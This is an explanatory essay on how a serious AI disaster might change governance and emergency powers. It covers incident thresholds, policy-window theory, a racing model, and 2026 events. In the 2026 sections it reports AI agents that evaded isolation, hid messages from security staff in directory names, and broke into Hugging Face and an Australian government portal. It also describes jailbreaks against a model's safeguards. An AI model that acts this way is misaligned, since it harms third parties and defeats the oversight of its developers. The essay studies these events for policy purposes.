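# How a First Serious AI Disaster Would Reshape Governance, and Whether Emergency Measures Would Last

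## What counts as a serious AI disaster, and what is an emergency measure?

An emergency measure is a power, order or rule that a government adopts quickly in response to a crisis and justifies by that crisis, often with less scrutiny than ordinary law receives. Governments have taken such measures during wars and epidemics and after terrorist attacks and industrial accidents, and they have begun to plan for crises that artificial intelligence might cause. In February 2025, China's leadership published a national emergency plan that lists "artificial intelligence security" among the risks officials must monitor. That September, California enacted a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

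Some analysts think a crisis could also make new rules possible. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London foreign-policy institute, suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become feasible only when the consequences of inaction have become too serious. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more guarded and says the default response could plausibly be good or bad. This raises two questions: how well governments' first response would fit the event that prompted it, and how much of that response would remain once the danger had passed. The second question arises because of the ratchet effect, the claim that government power rises in a crisis and afterwards falls only part of the way back.

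### Disasters and warning shots

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has tried to give governments common definitions. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or a serious and irreversible breakdown of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. Events that could have led to harm but did not, including near misses, are AI hazards.

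The definition is relative because it depends on capacity to cope. An attack that shuts forty hospitals might overwhelm a small country but only strain a large one. For the study of emergency powers, a serious AI disaster is best understood as an event in which an AI system materially contributes to harm so large that ordinary services and law cannot deal with it, and a national government has to step in.

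A warning shot is an AI event that causes or nearly causes serious harm and reveals a larger danger while recovery is still possible. Writers use the term differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build human-level AI, reserves it for a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment". *Warning shots*, a recent forum post, extends it to less harmful events such as the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would use it only when nothing bad happened, since otherwise the event is simply a disaster.

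Gwern's deeper objection, quoted in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, is that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern was writing about the misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, which some people saw as a sign of things to come and others as a minor bug that engineers would soon patch. Large harms might not settle such disagreements either. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study which found that sceptics about AI risk would raise their estimate of the existential risk from 0.10% to 0.25% after a series of events that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

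So "warning shot" is of little use as a legal trigger, meaning the event or finding that officials must establish before they may use an emergency power. Legislators have instead looked for things officials can count.

### Thresholds in law

California's Senate Bill 53 contains the best-known numbers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the statute pins this down as a model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

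- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 was a drafting choice. An earlier version of the California bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York's legislature also began with 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, for its RAISE Act. It then dropped that test and adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's AI Act sets a far lower threshold, counting a single death as a "serious incident".

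China has a general system for grading emergencies, with no separate one for AI. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), the country's Emergency Response Law, sorts natural disasters, accidents and public-health events into four tiers by social harm and extent, with "especially major" at the top. The CPC Central Committee and State Council's *国家突发事件总体应急预案* (2025), the national emergency plan, repeats the tiers but gives no casualty figures for any kind of emergency, leaving the grading standards to the State Council or the departments it names. The plan also instructs officials to raise the response level decisively for improbable, high-risk and extraordinary events, which gives them wide discretion in the kind of situation an AI disaster would present.

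*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. It treats this as consistent with both SB 53 and the top tier of China's natural disaster relief plan. An older edition of that plan, *国家自然灾害救助应急预案*, fits this comparison poorly, because its top level starts at 200 deaths and 30 to 50 deaths trigger only the lowest of its four national levels.

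| Rule | Level of harm | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties | A report within 2 days (infrastructure), 10 days (death) or 15 days (other cases) |
| California SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Published safety plans from large developers; a report within 15 days if the harm occurs, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
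| China's disaster relief plan (older edition), Level I | 200 deaths, or 1 million people in need of relocation or urgent aid | Command by the national disaster reduction committee |
| China's national emergency plan (2025), "especially major" | No figure | Decisions by the central leadership |

The Californian and European thresholds in the table trigger paperwork, not a shutdown. They still matter for emergency powers because a legislature in a hurry is likely to use an existing definition.

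*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests ten incidents against eight escalation criteria to examine what such definitions miss. A breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users falls below both of California's numerical thresholds. Harm that accumulates also falls below them. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, each a modest harm when assessed alone. Most of the triggers also require confirmed harm. In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) becomes a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. California makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

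In public health, a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues want a similar reporting duty for a short list of AI events: stolen model weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of developer control. Such a list would bring warnings sooner. But if a legislature attached coercive powers to the list instead of a duty to report, officials could act before anyone had shown that harm was likely.

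### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The size of a disaster says little about the remedy, which depends more on how the harm came about.

In a misuse case, a person uses an AI system to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or hack a power company. The danger comes from that person having that capability, so the natural responses are police work, identity checks on users and limits on the dangerous function. Switching off one model achieves little if the attacker can use another or has already downloaded a copy.

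An accident is an unintended failure of a deployed system. Chatham House lists financial markets frozen by cascading AI failures as one form an AI crisis might take. The response to an accident most resembles a product recall, in which officials remove the faulty system from the setting where it failed, investigate, and let it return after repair. The same underlying model may be harmless in another setting, such as a translation service. In early 2026, China took a similar step on a small scale with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer). The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread instructions and delete emails or production data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security.

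Loss of control means that an AI system acts autonomously against its developer's wishes and the developer can no longer stop it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. An order to the developer would not stop the copy. The government would need to find it, know which agency was in charge, and have legal power over the companies that own the computers.

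Mengesha and colleagues also tried to measure how much the type of event matters. They rated 13 of the 65 state capabilities they had listed against scenarios of several kinds. They judged as many as 12 of the 13 indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios, but few in biological ones. The pilot was small, with at most two ratings for each capability, and the scenarios differed as much within a type as between types. A label such as "loss of control" is therefore only a first guide to the response, and officials may not have the right label at the start. If an AI agent broke into a hospital network, the first hours of evidence could look the same whether a criminal sent it, a tester misconfigured it or it acted on its own. The second way an event can count as a catastrophe under California's definition, unsupervised criminal conduct by a model, could cover all three cases.

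### Kinds of emergency measure

Whether a rule is an emergency measure depends on how it came about. California's reporting duty took almost nine months to pass from bill to statute, as part of a general law on AI safety. Had the legislature passed the same duty in the week after a disaster, it would have been an emergency measure. The main kinds that governments could use against AI are these:

- Shutdown order: a government order to stop running, offering or training an AI model. The press often calls the power a kill switch.
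- Access restriction: a limit on who may use a model, or on which of its functions they may use.
- Training pause: a temporary ban on training new models, usually those above a set level of capability or computing power.
- Licensing: a rule that developers need official permission before they train or release a model.
- Compulsory reporting: a duty to tell the government about incidents, test results or planned models.
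- Surveillance of computing power: official monitoring of large data centres, or a duty on their owners to identify big customers and watch for rogue AI systems.
- State takeover: government control of a developer, its models or its computers.
- New agency: a public body with its own staff, budget and powers over AI.

Proposals made before any disaster include longer-term versions of several of these measures. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand, and later to use it for a worldwide "Halt" that could last decades. They also describe, and advise against, a US National Project in which the government itself races to build advanced AI. By contrast, the US order of June 2026 took only two AI models offline, for 18 days.

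### How a measure ends

An emergency measure can end in four ways. It can lapse under a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It can be repealed by a deliberate decision. It can be narrowed, so that it stays in force but applies to fewer models, users or purposes. Or it can be normalised, which means the legislature moves the power into permanent, ordinary law and it outlasts the emergency. Scholars call the withdrawal or narrowing of emergency measures after a crisis retrenchment. Normalisation is the opposite, although the original emergency law may disappear in both cases.

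An emergency measure can end in law years before or after it ends in practice. If a duty on cloud companies to monitor their customers expires, the companies may keep the monitoring software because they have paid for it, and the agency may keep the files. A power can also stay on the statute book long after officials have stopped using it.

China's national plan requires whoever starts an emergency response to end it once the threat is under control. Officials must then promptly disband the on-site command post, return requisitioned property where they can, and pay compensation for what they damaged. But the authority that took the emergency powers decides when to end the response, and the plan sets no deadline for that decision.

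### Proportionate and reversible

A measure is proportionate if it is no broader, harsher or longer than the danger requires, given the alternatives available. China's plan similarly requires measures to suit the nature, degree and extent of the harm the event may cause. A measure is reversible if officials can end it in law and restore the earlier state in practice.

Suppose criminals use an AI model's ability to operate other computers to lock the patient records of twenty hospitals. The government orders the developer to disable that ability for thirty days for customers who have not proved their identity. The order is proportionate if closing the criminals' accounts would not have stopped the attacks. It is also reversible, since the developer can restore the ability in an afternoon. Banning the whole model for a year would be less proportionate, because schools and translators would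 lose a service that had no part in the attacks. It would also be harder to reverse. A minister could revoke the ban with a signature, but by then many customers would have rebuilt their systems around a rival product, and some would never return. If the government instead ordered every copy of the model erased, repealing the order could not restore the model.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish restoring a technical system after harm from restoring the society around it, and the same distinction applies equally well to remedies. A proportionate remedy may also be irreversible. If a model could guide an amateur through making a deadly pathogen, and every safeguard failed, permanently erasing the model might be the narrowest measure that worked.

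## Do disasters change how a technology is governed?

Disasters sometimes change how governments control a technology, but the size of the harm is a poor predictor of whether they do. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the best-known explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). The book drew on 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s.

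### Policy windows and focusing events

Kingdon described three largely independent processes. People come to see a condition as a problem government should deal with, often because of a crisis or a worrying statistic. Specialists draft proposals, debate them and discard most. The political mood shifts with elections, public opinion and pressure from organised interests. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable mood coincide. During this short period, a law that was politically out of reach can pass.

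A disaster mainly affects whether people recognise a problem, and Kingdon found that it rarely does even that alone. Usually it reinforces a worry people already had. If nobody has a workable bill, the chance to pass one may be gone before anyone writes it, because news coverage fades, officials leave, or legislators pass something minor and feel that they have dealt with the matter. Proposals also often come before problems. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" spend years promoting a favoured measure and wait for an event to attach it to, so a law that passes soon after a disaster may have been proposed long before it and fit it only loosely.

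Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, tested part of this account in *After Disaster* (1997). Birkland defined a focusing event as one that was sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come, concentrated in one place or community, and that became known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. The book compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. It uses news coverage and testimony at congressional hearings to track how much attention each kind of event drew and what people talked about afterwards.

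Attention generally rose after large events, but what witnesses discussed at the hearings that followed depended heavily on who had organised beforehand. Seismologists and engineers used hearings after earthquakes to press for research and safer buildings. Hearings after hurricanes, which had no comparable professional lobby, dealt mostly with relief for the last storm. After an oil spill, environmental groups could point to visible damage. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania that released very little radiation, the nuclear industry and its critics drew opposite lessons from the same facts.

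Hearings measure attention, and a committee can hold them on a subject for a year without producing a law. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland examined what governments learn from disasters and found that disasters put a subject on the agenda far more reliably than they changed policy in a way that reflected the causes of the event.

### Three disasters that led to something

The tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had by then been arguing about oil-spill liability for about fifteen years. In 1986 it created a trust fund to pay for clean-ups but did not pass the law needed to raise or spend the money. One lasting obstacle was a dispute over whether federal rules should override stricter state ones. After the spill, Congress let states keep their stricter rules and passed the Oil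 Pollution Act without a vote against it in either house. President George H. W. Bush signed it in August 1990. The Act put the trust fund into operation, raised shipowners' liability and required double hulls on new tankers.

The Morris worm led to a new institution much faster. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that slowed or disabled perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Administrators at several universities worked out how to stop it but struggled to tell one another, because many had disconnected from the network they normally used to talk. Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency was funding a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, the first computer emergency response team. It could collect reports and give advice but had no power to give orders. Prosecutors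 didn't need a new law to charge Morris, because Congress had passed a computer-crime statute two years earlier.

The Chernobyl disaster led to two treaties within five months. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. By 26 September, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had adopted one convention requiring states to notify others of an accident that might spread radiation across borders, and another organising assistance. Treaties are rarely adopted that quickly. The IAEA already had technical staff and treaty lawyers, the Soviet Union was already a member, and the drafters could build on voluntary guidelines the agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The conventions were also modest, and set no safety standards for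 reactors.

The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top rating on the international accident scale as Chernobyl, but the action plan that followed was non-binding. The notification treaties already existed by then, and most of the damage fell inside Japan.

### Why COVID-19 led to so little prevention

COVID-19 caused roughly 15 to 35 million extra deaths. Governments took sweeping emergency measures during the pandemic but have done much less to prevent or prepare for another one, even where the remedies are well understood and fairly cheap, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and cleaning indoor air. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. They left the contentious part, how to share pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them, to an annex to be negotiated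 later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign for a halt to frontier AI development, find laboratory safety the most telling example. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they point out that biosecurity experts were already worried about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious, and that many people thought a laboratory leak might have started the pandemic. Few researchers do this work, so a ban would have disrupted little. The research nevertheless continued largely unrestricted around the world, although by 2025 the US government was moving to stop funding it. The subject also became more partisan.

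Public-health experts had plenty of proposals ready, so a lack of them cannot explain this. Disagreement about the cause explains more. Nobody seriously disputed the source of the oil in Prince William Sound or the radiation over Sweden, whereas scientists still argue about how the pandemic began. Who would pay for the remedy also differed. Congress could make shipowners and oil companies pay much of the bill for oil spills, but better pandemic preparation requires many governments to spend money every year on something voters never see if it works. After both Chernobyl and the Morris worm, a single existing body could also take the next step almost at once.

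These are a few famous cases chosen with hindsight, so they support only a rough expectation. They suggest that faster responses tend to be weaker. The quickest ones created a team to help with computer emergencies and a duty to notify neighbouring countries of a nuclear accident. The Oil Pollution Act, which imposed substantial costs on an industry, took a year and a half of legislative work after the spill, on top of the fifteen years before it.

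### Would an AI warning shot lead to restraint?

People who expect a warning shot to make strict AI regulation possible reason much as Kingdon would. The danger seems abstract to most voters and legislators. They expect a visible event to make it concrete, and everyone would know that everyone else had seen it too, which would make it easier for politicians to act. They can cite the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a mild precedent, since it alarmed some people without causing a disaster. Within about a year, several governments were setting up institutes to test advanced models, and Britain had held an international summit on AI safety, though the summit's declaration was not binding.

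Yudkowsky and Soares expect a disaster to change less. They say AI systems have already lied to their operators, cheated on tests and tried to escape from laboratory settings. People around 2010 thought such events would make the world take notice, but the response has mostly been indifference. Each event looked minor or contrived, and when a slightly worse one followed, it was no longer news. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies could learn from a failure as engineers do. After a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Nobody can yet trace a modern AI model's behaviour to its causes in that way, so a developer usually retrains the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

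Their more distinctive worry is that people would draw the wrong lesson. They argue that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could recover from, so any survivable disaster would come from a weaker system, and observers could blame its weakness. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping to make a pathogen, a company might say that a smarter chatbot would have seen through the trick, or that the country urgently needed better AI to design vaccines. A company might respond the same way to a cyberattack, since the skills that let a model break into a network also help defenders find the holes first.

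Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, is more concerned with the confusion of the first days. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients after concluding that their deaths would minimise suffering and cost. News would arrive one hospital at a time. Early reports would blame a power cut or a faulty software update, lawyers would offer explanations that protected their clients, and much of the public would have lost interest by the time investigators found the cause. Some commentators might debate end-of-life care instead. Elmore concludes that an event works as a warning only for people who already have an idea of what it would mean.

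That conclusion is close to Birkland's finding about earthquakes and hurricanes, and Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept the optimistic case on the same terms. They cite the Iraq war. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew a government that had little to do with them, because some officials had already wanted to. Politicians who already favoured a ban on superintelligence might likewise use a small accident caused by a much weaker system to get one. The remaining dispute is over how much the disaster itself would change people's minds. The pessimists have good evidence that small laboratory incidents change little, but no comparable evidence about an AI disaster that kills thousands, and the Exxon Valdez shows that a single event can end a very long deadlock.

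### A race in which the cost of disaster cancels out

A warning shot might fail even if everyone understood it. That is the claim of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two racers, chiefly the United States and China, each deciding whether to deploy human-level AI before the other. The one that deploys is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

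- *V*, the value of the AI system if it is safe;
- *I*, what the leader has to invest;
- *p*, the chance that the system is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research, though by less and less;
- *D*, the cost to each racer of a catastrophe if it is unsafe;
- *S*, the follower's share of the prize, which the paper puts close to zero.

The expected payoffs are then:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

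Follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

A racer prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is the larger of the two. Both payoffs include the same catastrophe term, (1 − *p*)*D*, so it cancels, and the racer deploys once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*). Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change this threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that the investment is 10, the chance of safety is one half, a catastrophe would cost each racer 100, and the follower gets nothing. Each racer will deploy once the prize is worth more than 20. A developer with no rival, weighing only its own gains and losses, would wait until the prize was worth 120. The paper calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", because racers inside it deploy even though they expect to lose. Now suppose a warning shot convinces both racers that a catastrophe would cost 200. The lone developer would wait for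 a prize of 220, but the racers would still deploy at 20, so the warning widens the region without slowing the race.

The risk of catastrophe can even speed racers up. Suppose each racer thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. Deploying first then looks like a way to protect the world, and the reason to do so grows stronger as the possible catastrophe gets worse. With a catastrophe cost of 100 and the same investment, the threshold falls from about 17 to zero.

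The cancellation depends on assumptions that a disaster could invalidate. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the follower faces the same risk as the leader at the same moment, so waiting does not reduce the risk. If one racer's restraint led the other to deploy later, after more safety research, the follower's risk would be lower and the harm from a catastrophe would matter again. It would also matter if both could agree not to deploy. The paper cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. In that model, players choose before the race has begun, whereas in *Strategic Preemption* they are already racing.

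The argument about warning shots has another gap. The size of the catastrophe cancels out of the racers' decision, but its probability does not cancel completely, because an unsafe system also yields no prize. Racers would probably learn more from a real accident about how likely failure is than about how bad it could be. If they lowered their estimate of the chance of safety from one half to one quarter, their threshold for deploying would double from 20 to 40. That is some restraint, but it is still far below the 340 at which a lone developer with the same estimate would deploy.

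The paper also identifies two remedies that would remove the suicide region. One is a private liability for the leader alone, who would deposit money before deployment and forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. To align each racer's incentives with their joint interest, the liability must equal twice the cost of the catastrophe to each, or 200 in the original example. Nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as the paper notes, but a smaller sum would still raise the threshold and might suit disasters that people could survive. The other remedy is to share the prize, and in the example, guaranteeing the follower 45% would be enough. Monitoring helps while it shows that a rival is far behind, but it may set off a sprint once it shows that a rival is about to finish.

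The paper's argument is based on reasoning about incentives. Its main real-world support is that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of the dangers, but ordinary commercial optimism could explain that just as well. The racers in its model are sovereign states with no authority above them, whereas a government can change the payoffs for companies on its own territory by law. The model is therefore more useful for predicting whether a disaster would produce an agreement between Washington and Beijing than whether it would produce an American or Australian statute.

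### The AI intrusions of 2026

In the summer of 2026 several companies' AI models broke into other organisations' computers. The damage was slight compared with any of the disasters above, so these events test only whether small warning shots change governance.

The most serious incident began inside OpenAI. In May, agents running on an unreleased model, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, found that they could leave files for one another in a tool that OpenAI used to distribute software packages. According to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, they also exploited the tool to send requests to the internet. On 5 July security staff opened an incident and wiped the files, without realising that the agents were using them as a message board. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt it by hiding messages in directory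 names. Some then broke into Hugging Face and reached internal datasets and credentials. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 1,206 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and more than 700 that took part in the attack.

OpenAI switched off a model's guardrails for a hacking test, and the model attacked Hugging Face just to steal the test answers, as Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI identified itself five days later.

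People disagreed at once about what the intrusion meant. OpenAI at first understood it mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's later *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed it to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and called it the most severe activity of the kind the company had found. In August OpenAI used the phrase "warning shot". Cris Thomas, of the security company Semgrep, replied that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and let it run after the warning signs appeared. People hardly disputed the facts, which supported both a story about dangerous AI and one about a careless company, much as one would expect from Gwern's objection.

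The Medicare breach was smaller still, and it affected a government. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a public statistics portal and took some non-public data. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past runs. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read the message for about 36 hours. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, shows that the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after that email. OpenAI said the agent had compromised no private information.

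Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between the end of July and early September in which its Claude models entered real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the targets were real, and found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also broken into companies' systems during tests.

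The companies had records of what their own models had done and decided to publish them, which made attribution manageable, though Elmore had expected it to be very difficult. Attribution was still slow, and the Australian government waited almost three months to hear about the portal. An attacker using a downloaded model would have no reason to volunteer any information.

### What the incidents changed

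The clearest effects were inside OpenAI. In mid-August the company announced tighter safeguards for its most advanced models, a step that *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) links to the intrusion. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company would pause some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The immediate reason for that halt, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), was a new lapse that the August safeguards had evidently not prevented, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. When training resumed, frontier runs had no live internet connection, and the company had a central system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

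OpenAI stopped on its own for days, which a strict reading of the race model makes unlikely. But a leading developer can pause that long without losing much of its lead, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

Australia went further than any other government. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator to enforce safety standards on every frontier AI company operating in the country, with financial penalties. Companies would also have to notify the government rapidly of incidents such as misaligned behaviour. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the regulator as a response to the Medicare breach. Albanese also accepted the recommendations of an official inquiry into the breach, which included possible changes to criminal law because it was unclear whether the intrusion was a crime.

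Before the breach became public, Canberra was already preparing AI laws to start in 2027 and planning new rules for data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). It had also angered Washington by barring children under 16 from social media, so it had some experience of regulating American technology companies over American objections. The duty to report AI incidents resembles an existing rule that requires firms to disclose a cyber intrusion within 72 hours. Most plausibly, the breach added urgency and shaped particular provisions, above all rapid notification, in a law that Australia would probably have passed in some form anyway. This fits Kingdon's account well, because a trivial theft of statistics gave a recognisable problem to a government that already had a bill on the way and voters inclined to approve.

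In the United States the link is harder to establish. On 14 September, when most of the intrusions were already public, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Then on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). His tone softened after the incidents, but not steadily, and an election took place during the same period. His government had also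 acted against AI models before the Hugging Face intrusion, when it ordered two of them offline in June.

Opinion polls have a similar problem of timing. In an October survey by AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither figure measures what the same people thought in June. In 2023, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, so many Americans were already wary well before the agents reached Hugging Face.

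Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but their themes were jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests and ballot measures, but that the result had made strong AI legislation much more likely. If so, public concern that came largely from household worries may do more to bring about regulation of rogue agents than the agents' own actions did.

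By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes one that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That provision fits what happened to Hugging Face and Services Australia unusually closely, which suggests that those incidents influenced the text but doesn't prove it. Several states had been writing AI safety laws since at least 2025. None of the three proposals had become law, and any that passed the new Congress would still need Trump's signature.

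## What happened when the United States first cut off AI models in an emergency?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an existing law, an export-control statute from 2018, to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the AI company Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide within hours. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, on 30 June.

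Officials acted on a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, not in response to a disaster. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker did any damage that way. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast a government can stop a model under existing law, but much weaker evidence of what one would do after thousands of deaths.

### The launch and the warning

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations, through Project Glasswing, that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its protections included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic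 deliberately made them overcautious, so they also blocked many harmless requests.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a class of dangerous behaviours. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), though the company thought someone probably would eventually.

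On 2 June President Trump had issued an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and Anthropic gave officials an early look at the new model. But the company and the government were already in a bitter dispute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, traces the dispute to February, when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company went to court.

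The warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had obtained cyberattack information from Fable 5 that the model's safeguards should have blocked. It is unclear whether the government had asked for the test (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings, Digital Today reported, and the administration decided they were serious enough to act on.

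Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest timeline of the next day. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei that this was a bad decision. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. Fable 5's users had lost access.

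### How export law reached a chatbot

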